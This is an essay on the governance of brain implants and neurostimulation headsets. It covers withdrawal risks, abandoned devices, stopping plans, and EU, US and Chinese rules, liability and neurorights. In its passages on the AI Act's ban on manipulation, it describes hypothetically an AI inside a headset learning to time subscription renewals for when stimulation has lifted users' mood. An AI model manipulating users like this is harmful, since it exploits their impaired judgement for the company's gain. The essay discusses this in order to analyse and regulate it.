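Switching off a stimulator can be dangerous even when the device is working badly. Doctors have described a rare withdrawal syndrome in people with Parkinson's disease who lose stimulation after many years. It can cause severe rigidity and fever, medication may not control it, and some patients have died. A flat battery or an infected lead can therefore become an emergency, and the patient may need new hardware quickly.

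Removing an implant also requires surgery. Ruiz-Mateos Serrano and colleagues note that fully implanted systems usually need a bulky unit in the chest or skull, with long wires to the electrodes. Surgeons sometimes leave parts behind because taking them out would be riskier. The person then still has the remaining risks of an implant, and possibly restrictions on MRI scans, without any of its benefits.

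People can also lose something they value when a device that only records stops working. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had had severe epilepsy since early childhood, and according to the Star-Telegram she could not go to the supermarket alone. In 2010, at 49, she received an experimental implant from the Seattle company NeuroVista that warned her when a seizure was likely. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes her fear before the operation and her feeling that she deserved the chance.

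Leggett lived happily with the device for three years. Then NeuroVista ran out of money, after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. She kept the implant for as long as the team would allow, but nobody would be able to help if its battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected. She wanted to keep it but consented to its removal. The doctors had good medical reasons for removing it, but the company's failure had left her with no option she would have chosen.

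*Embodiment and Estrangement* reports interviews from the trial. One participant said of her implant that "it became me" and that she had found herself through it. Another had the opposite experience, so a clinic cannot assume that every user will grieve if a device is removed, but it should ask before surgery how the person would cope without it.

People can be left with implants that the manufacturer no longer supports. Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people a limited form of vision. In 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that more than 350 people had received it, and that the company had stopped supporting it after running into financial trouble. Users could not count on repairs or replacement parts. One user, Barbara Campbell, had lost her artificial vision years earlier when her device failed in a New York subway station.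 She left the implant in place to avoid another operation.

Users of a brain implant would face the same problems as users of a retinal implant, and the device could be harder to remove. Its maker might also be the only organisation able to read its records or repair its decoder.

### A stopping plan to agree before implantation

The user, clinic and manufacturer should agree on a written plan while the user can still refuse the implant. It should cover at least these cases:

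| If this happens | First step | What to settle before surgery |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous side effect | Switch to a safe setting the clinic has already tested | Who can do this, day or night |
| The user wants to stop | Lower the stimulation or assistance in stages | How fast, and what treatment or equipment will replace it |
| Control becomes unreliable | Use another way to communicate or move | Who provides it and keeps it working |
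| Infection or a broken part | A surgeon assesses repair and removal | Which parts might stay in, and who pays |
| The trial ends | Continue support for the promised period | How many years, and what happens afterwards |
| The company fails | Another organisation takes over | Who receives the money, spare parts, software and records |

A promise of support is worth little if it depends on the company's survival. Suppose a trial has 30 participants, support costs €6,000 a year for each of them over ten years, and removal costs €40,000. The company would need

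$$30 \times (10 \times 6{,}000 + 40{,}000) = €3\ \text{million}$$

These costs are invented, but before the first operation the company should put the real sum where creditors cannot reach it. A small company may object that setting aside €100,000 a participant would prevent a useful trial. A shared insurance fund could reduce the burden, because not every company will fail. If one in four did, the average cost would be €25,000 a participant, plus a reserve for years when more fail. If a company cannot afford even its contribution to the fund, candidates should know before they volunteer.

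The plan also needs regular testing, because a fallback that works before surgery may stop working as the disease progresses. Tu describes a woman in Utrecht who used an implant to communicate at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of the implant eventually became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault, and she stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation. A clinic supporting someone like her should test the alternatives at least once a year and start looking for a new one as soon as the last working one begins to fail.

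## Assigning legal duties and responsibility

A stopping plan protects a user only if someone has a legal duty to carry it out. Few laws mention brain devices by name. Most duties depend on what the maker says a product is for, how risky regulators consider it and where the maker sells it, so two devices with similar effects on the brain can come under very different rules.

Two imaginary products show the difference. One is an adaptive implant for severe depression, whose AI controls when it delivers bursts of stimulation. The other is the attention headset from the imaginary trial, now sold for home use by a maker that claims only that it improves focus.

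### Which brain devices the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates AI systems, including those inside other products. Elizalde Carranza concludes in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* that the machine-learning software in brain devices generally fits the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Most adaptive stimulators in patients today follow simple threshold rules, so the Act may not apply to them. It would apply to the imaginary implant and headset because both use models that learned from data.

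The duty to provide for human oversight under Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A brain device can become high-risk in two ways:

- Its AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Most medical brain devices qualify this way, and the duties apply from 2 August 2028.
- Its use is on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, which includes emotion recognition. The duties then apply from 2 December 2027.

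The European Union set both dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing that has since been updated.

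A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. If two firms launch nearly identical implants, one in July 2028 and the other in September, only the second has to provide for human oversight from the start. The first has a reason not to improve its controller, because a significant improvement would bring the implant under the full rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but it is unclear whether that includes an implant that a public hospital prescribes.

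The oversight duty could also become narrower. The amendment requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already gives equal protection. The Commission may limit Article 14, which covers human oversight, but a full exemption would be hard to justify because device law has no comparable article.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make a larger change by revising device law and the AI Act's list of product laws. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that device rules would become the primary framework for medical AI. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). An implant maker should therefore design for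 human oversight now, though it cannot yet know which law will require it in 2028.

The list of sensitive uses may cover some devices that device law does not. Elizalde Carranza points out that emotion recognition under the Act includes recognising intentions, and that brain signals can count as the biometric data involved. Read literally, the Act would treat a gaming headset that decoded which way the player wanted to move as high-risk. It could also ban a BCI that lets a technician control a machine, because it prohibits emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. A court would probably read the prohibition more narrowly, but companies cannot rely on that yet.

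Elizalde Carranza also suggests that the Act's rule on profiling (automated evaluation of personal traits) brings in many self-care devices. That seems too broad, because the rule denies an exemption to systems already on the list but doesn't add new ones.

### Stimulators with no medical purpose

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sorts medical devices by risk from Class I to Class III, with deep brain stimulators in Class III. It also covers certain products that have no medical purpose but carry similar risks. Annex XVI lists these products, including equipment that changes brain activity by sending electric currents, or magnetic or electromagnetic fields, through the skull.

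The focus headset cannot avoid device law by making no medical claims. According to Elizalde Carranza, the Commission put non-medical stimulators of this kind in Class III in 2022, whereas most medical stimulators that work from outside the skull are in Class IIb. The same headset could therefore face stricter rules when a company sells it to healthy people than when a clinic uses it to treat patients. That is defensible if healthy users have less to gain, but critics attacked the scientific basis for the Class III classification, and Elizalde Carranza describes that classification as under review. Moving the headset down to Class IIb would not free it from the AI Act's high-risk duties, because an outside body would still have to assess it.

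Annex XVI still doesn't cover headsets that only record. It also excludes implants for healthy people, because nobody was selling any when the Commission wrote the detailed rules. The wording also appears to omit ultrasound and ordinary sound, which are neither currents nor electromagnetic fields. A sleep headband that plays quiet tones in time with slow brain waves, or an ultrasound headset that changes mood, could therefore be sold under general product safety law if its maker claimed no medical benefit. Start-ups are already developing ultrasound interfaces. The Commission can add products to the annex, and ultrasound stimulators should be among the first.

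### When influencing a brain becomes illegal manipulation

The AI Act bans some practices outright, and its original bans have applied since February 2025. The ban on manipulation is the most relevant to brain devices. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
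2. The system uses techniques that are subliminal (outside a person's awareness), purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. These techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines give the example of a game that players control through a headset. The ban would apply if the game's AI secretly trained players' brains to reveal bank details in a way that could do them significant harm. The ban does not cover brain interfaces in general. It can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because an AI system may learn manipulative techniques from its training. However, a provider can avoid the ban if the effect was incidental and the provider had taken proper precautions. Fines can reach €35 million or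 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is partly why the Commission wants the bans read narrowly.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many practices from the ban. Suppose the focus headset's AI learns that users are more likely to renew a €10 monthly subscription just after stimulation has lifted their mood. Users don't notice the influence, and some who would otherwise have cancelled renew. Even if the first three conditions are met, losing €10 a month is probably not significant harm, though consumer law might still forbid the practice. The ban would be much easier to apply if the AI instead encouraged people to use the headset so late that they stopped sleeping.

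The depression implant also works outside the patient's awareness and may change their decisions. But the Act's preamble says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, including those on consent. A patient's protection therefore depends partly on whether their consent remains valid. Some other dangers in the guidelines are still speculative. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* questions whether any real case of "dream hacking", or influencing people through their dreams, would currently meet the conditions.

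### How US law treats treatment and wellness

US law defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it to treat a disease or to affect the structure or function of the body. To test the depression implant in patients, a company would need the FDA's permission and an ethics board's approval. To sell it, the company would need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, which requires evidence that the implant is safe and effective for depression in particular. US law has no general counterpart to Article 14. Instead, the FDA reviews the implant's controls and instructions as part of the device, and may approve a plan for later software changes.

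The focus headset's maker might claim the wellness exemption. The FDA does not enforce device requirements for low-risk products marketed only with general wellness claims, which can include claims about concentration. A headband that only records attention can qualify. A stimulator is much less likely to, because the 2019 version of the policy listed a neurostimulation product marketed to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low-risk. Companies have nonetheless sold scalp stimulators directly to the public for over a decade, often with wellness claims, and the FDA has seldom intervened.

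The Federal Trade Commission can act against false advertising. In 2016 the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games agreed to pay $2 million over claims that the games improved performance at work and school and delayed mental decline. Such cases can deter companies from inventing benefits, but they do little for a customer whose headset works as advertised and also makes them reckless.

At least four states have added neural data to their privacy laws, but they define it differently:

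| State | What the law covers | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Neural data used, or intended for use, to identify someone | Consent before a company processes it |
| California (in force 2025) | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | A right to limit certain uses |
| Montana (in force 2025) | Data from the central or peripheral nervous system | Consent for collection and for several later uses |
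| Connecticut (in force 2026) | Measurements of the central nervous system | Consent before a company processes it |

These differences affect which products and uses each law covers. A company that used EEG only to set a headset's current, and never to identify anyone, might fall outside Colorado's neural data rule but inside Connecticut's. California's law would cover a wristband that reads nerve signals to the hand, but Connecticut's probably would not. California's separate ban on collecting neural data from employees covers only the workplace. None of these privacy laws limits how strongly a device may stimulate the brain or assigns responsibility for supervising it.

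### China's guidelines for BCI research

China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidelines for BCI research in February 2024. They prioritize restoring lost functions. Researchers may explore non-medical uses such as regulating attention, sleep and memory, but only under strict regulation and with a clear benefit. The guidelines also warn against using BCIs to replace or weaken human decision-making before the technology has proved better than people and gained broad social acceptance.

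This addresses user autonomy more directly than US device law does. But the condition is odd, because a device could make better decisions than its user and still take away choices the user wants to keep. The guidelines are also advice for researchers, so a company selling a finished product needs to consult other rules.

China's separate rules on ethics review, which took effect in December 2023, are binding. They require a second review by outside experts for clinical research that uses invasive BCIs to treat neurological or psychiatric disorders, so the depression implant would need one. The rules also list human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour or emotions, so a trial of the focus headset might need a second review too if reviewers judged that it had such effects.

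### The implant and the headset compared

The table applies the European and American rules to both products. It assumes that the EU's current dates and classifications survive.

| | Depression implant | Focus headset |
|---|---|---|
| EU approval | Class III medical device | Class III, though it has no medical purpose |
| EU duty to build in human oversight | Maker, from August 2028 | Maker, from August 2028 |
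| EU duty to assign an overseer | The hospital or clinic that uses the system | None when someone uses it privately |
| US approval | Trial permission, then premarket approval | Device review, unless the FDA accepts that it is low-risk |
| US oversight after sale | Maker reports serious problems; doctor owes the patient proper care | Often only the user |
| Neural data | Mostly medical privacy law | State privacy law, where it exists |

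The most important difference is that nobody has to assign an overseer when people buy a headset for themselves. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not place these duties on someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes, though the European Commission explains that the provider's duties still apply. The headset's maker therefore has to supply controls and instructions, but nobody has to check whether the buyer can use them after six months of stimulation.

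The implant patient is treated by a hospital, but none of these rules specifically covers an overseer whose judgement the device may have changed. Article 14 addresses the risk that overseers will rely too much on an AI's output, but it does not require evidence from before treatment or a second person who can report changes the patient has missed. A hospital could comply by training a nurse to read the implant's records, without asking the patient's partner whether the patient had changed.

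Regulators can demand safety reports and order a recall, but none of these rules makes a company set aside money to maintain implants after the company fails. An ethics board can require this for a trial by refusing approval until the money is in place, but nobody has an equivalent power over a headset company that shuts down its servers.

Testing rules also fit stimulators poorly. The 2026 amendment lets companies test high-risk AI in medical devices under real-world conditions before sale, alongside the existing rules on clinical trials. One of the AI Act's conditions for such tests is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the AI's decisions. Nobody can reverse a burst of current after the device delivers it, so regulators will have to decide whether stopping the next one is enough.

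### What international bodies proposed in 2026

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, thinks that regulating one device at a time misses part of the problem. Its September statement, which the Ethics Advice Mechanism published, concerns "neuro-AI infrastructures". These include the devices, data pipelines, AI models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data. era.gv.at's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five recommendations:

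- stronger protection for neural data and for what AI infers from it;
- responsible development of brain foundation models, which are large models trained on many people's recordings and adapted to many tasks;
- protection from disproportionate control where such data affects important decisions;
- European public bodies with the capacity to govern these infrastructures;
- a check of whether existing EU law is adequate.

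The shift to infrastructure makes sense for shared models. If ten companies build headsets on one model that misreads older people's brain activity, ten separate assessments may each treat the fault as a minor local problem. But the approach could spread responsibility so widely that nobody can tell who should fix the model. The group accepts that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed, and asks for governance in proportion to both present and plausible future capabilities. The legal check is probably the most useful recommendation in the short term, because it could find specific omissions such as ultrasound.

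In its 2019 recommendation on neurotechnology, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had already asked governments and companies to safeguard personal brain data and anticipate misuse. The recommendation is not binding, and it leaves countries to define which data deserve protection. The differences between American states show how much protection depends on that definition.

Inside BCI (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants states to prohibit compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the justice system. The ban would cover brain-based lie detection, attempts to predict behaviour, decoders that claim to read thoughts or memories, and stimulation. He also wants any consent to be revocable, be given only after access to an independent lawyer, and meet the highest standards of proof. Independent scientists would have to validate any brain-based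 evidence before a court admits it. The recommendations do not bind governments and have no timetable.

This kind of coercion has already happened. Since the 2000s, police in India have used a test in which a suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software checks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that forcing someone to take a related test violates the protection against self-incrimination. Testing with consent remains legal, and some suspects request it to clear their names. A total ban would deprive them of that chance. But an unreliable test would be of little help to them, and a suspect who refuses may look guilty.

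The report also warns that authorities could obtain recordings from consumer devices. Someone who bought the focus headset to help them concentrate while checking invoices might later have its data used in a criminal investigation. Limits on what data the company keeps are therefore needed even if police use is restricted.

### New rights for the mind, or better use of old ones

Some scholars argue that human rights law needs new "neurorights". They say that older rights rest on the assumption that others could not access a person's thoughts, and that brain devices may weaken this assumption. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues made a similar call the same year.

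Elizalde Carranza argues against creating new neurorights. The AI Act already restricts manipulation, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by beliefs or sexual orientation, and these restrictions can apply to brain data. Existing law also protects privacy, freedom of thought and, in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, mental integrity. Several international bodies have found no evident need for new rights, and the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for them from its website.

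The best reply is that the AI Act is a product law. It doesn't cover a stimulator that follows simple rules, and legislators delayed its main duties before they took effect. A constitutional right can bind a state hospital or prison whatever technology it uses, and is harder to weaken. But broad rights can be hard to apply. A right to psychological continuity might seem to forbid the change that a severely depressed patient hopes for, unless consent overrides it, in which case the patient's protection depends on the consent.

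Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete recordings of the brain activity of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. Supporters of the amendment can argue that it helped him, while sceptics can answer that the court also relied on older protections for privacy and mental integrity and might have reached the same result without it.

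For the two devices, specific duties would probably help more than new rights. A right to mental integrity does not specify how soon a clinic must call a patient after an alarm, or require a headset company to test ultrasound before selling it. New rights could still help by giving legislators a reason to write such duties.

### Who answers when everyone contributed

Suppose the maker of a depression implant releases an update that makes its detector more sensitive. In the same month, a psychiatrist raises the daily limit from 200 bursts to 300 because a patient named Tomas still has bad mornings. The AI now delivers nearly all 300 a day. Tomas feels wonderful, ignores a call from the clinic and borrows €40,000 for a business that fails, although nobody involved was reckless.

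Dividing the blame by cause does not work well here. Say that patients like Tomas had a 2% yearly risk of a dangerous mood change before these decisions. The update alone would have raised it to 4%, and so would the higher limit alone, but together they raised it to 10%:

$$\underbrace{10-2}_{\text{total added risk}} = 8 \qquad\qquad \underbrace{(4-2)+(4-2)}_{\text{risk each would have added alone}} = 4$$

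Half of the added risk comes only from the combination of the two decisions, so neither the maker nor the psychiatrist would have found it by checking their own. Someone needs a duty to check combinations before harm occurs. The maker is best placed to do this because it knows about the update and can collect the settings in use, while the psychiatrist may not know that the software changed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects in updates they control. Courts can presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes either too difficult for the injured person to prove. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to Tomas by showing that the psychiatrist also contributed to the harm, though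 Tomas's own fault may reduce what he receives.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, including injury and medically recognised psychological harm but not purely financial loss. If doctors diagnose mania, Tomas may be compensated for debts that resulted from it. If he was merely more confident than before, he probably cannot recover the money under this directive, even though stimulation may have changed his judgement. He would have to rely on national law and prove that someone was at fault.

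An American patient could find it harder to win a case against the device's maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest device review, blocks many state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. The patient can still sue a careless doctor, or a company that departed from what the FDA approved.

Compensation doesn't settle who is morally responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways its maker could not predict and its user could not control, so perhaps nobody deserves blame for the result. In Tomas's case, the maker never chose 300 bursts for him, the psychiatrist did not design the detector,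 and Tomas made his decision while the implant was affecting his mood.

The most convincing objection is that people can be responsible for using a machine they cannot predict. Releasing an unpredictable controller with wide limits and no one watching is an ordinary decision that others can judge. The tracing condition of meaningful human control rests on the same idea. The objection narrows the gap considerably but may not close it. If the maker tested the update properly, the psychiatrist chose a reasonable limit and the interaction was truly unforeseeable, the harm may have been bad luck, and blaming someone would be unfair.

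Tesink et al. (2026), in *Closed-loop neurotechnologies, agency and mental interference*, ask whether the device itself could wrong its user. An AI-driven implant may interfere with someone's mind in unforeseen ways, which might violate their mental rights if they had not consented. But if only a moral agent can violate rights, the device could do so only if it were a moral agent separate from the user. An implant that is simply a tool arguably cannot violate the user's rights, because it is not a moral agent. Arguably, neither can an implant that has become part of the user's own agency, because the user would then be acting on their own brain.

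This argument helps to explain why blaming "the AI" achieves nothing, since no present implant can understand an accusation or make amends. Its weakness is that a user needs protection whether or not the interference comes from an agent. A company that leaves loose rocks above a footpath may violate people's rights, even though a falling rock cannot. Likewise, a maker or clinician can wrong Tomas through a device that is not an agent. Treating the implant as part of him would be especially risky, because the maker could then describe the effects of its own software as his choices.

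Bhattacharjee and colleagues want AI systems that interpret brain signals to have fiduciary duties, the duties that doctors and lawyers owe the people who depend on them. Loyalty would require the system to serve the user rather than the company or an advertiser. Care would require competence and caution, and confidentiality would limit what the system does with the user's data. They argue that ordinary privacy law controls who sees data but does little to prevent subtle steering or gradual changes in the brain. They would build the duties into the software and back them with legislation and outside oversight.

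The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to an earlier proposal of this kind, for companies that hold people's online data. They pointed out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. Software makes the problem harder because an AI model, unlike a disloyal doctor, has no licence or money to lose, so the duties must bind the company that controls it.

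Loyalty also requires knowing the user's interests. Before the implant, Tomas might have wanted protection from rash loans, but when he borrowed the money he wanted to be left alone. A duty of loyalty cannot settle which wish to follow without an advance agreement like the one Ines made. But it could forbid clear betrayals without defining a good life for the user. For example, it could stop the headset company from timing a €10 renewal offer for when stimulation has lifted the user's mood, even though the harm is too small for the AI Act's ban on manipulation to apply.
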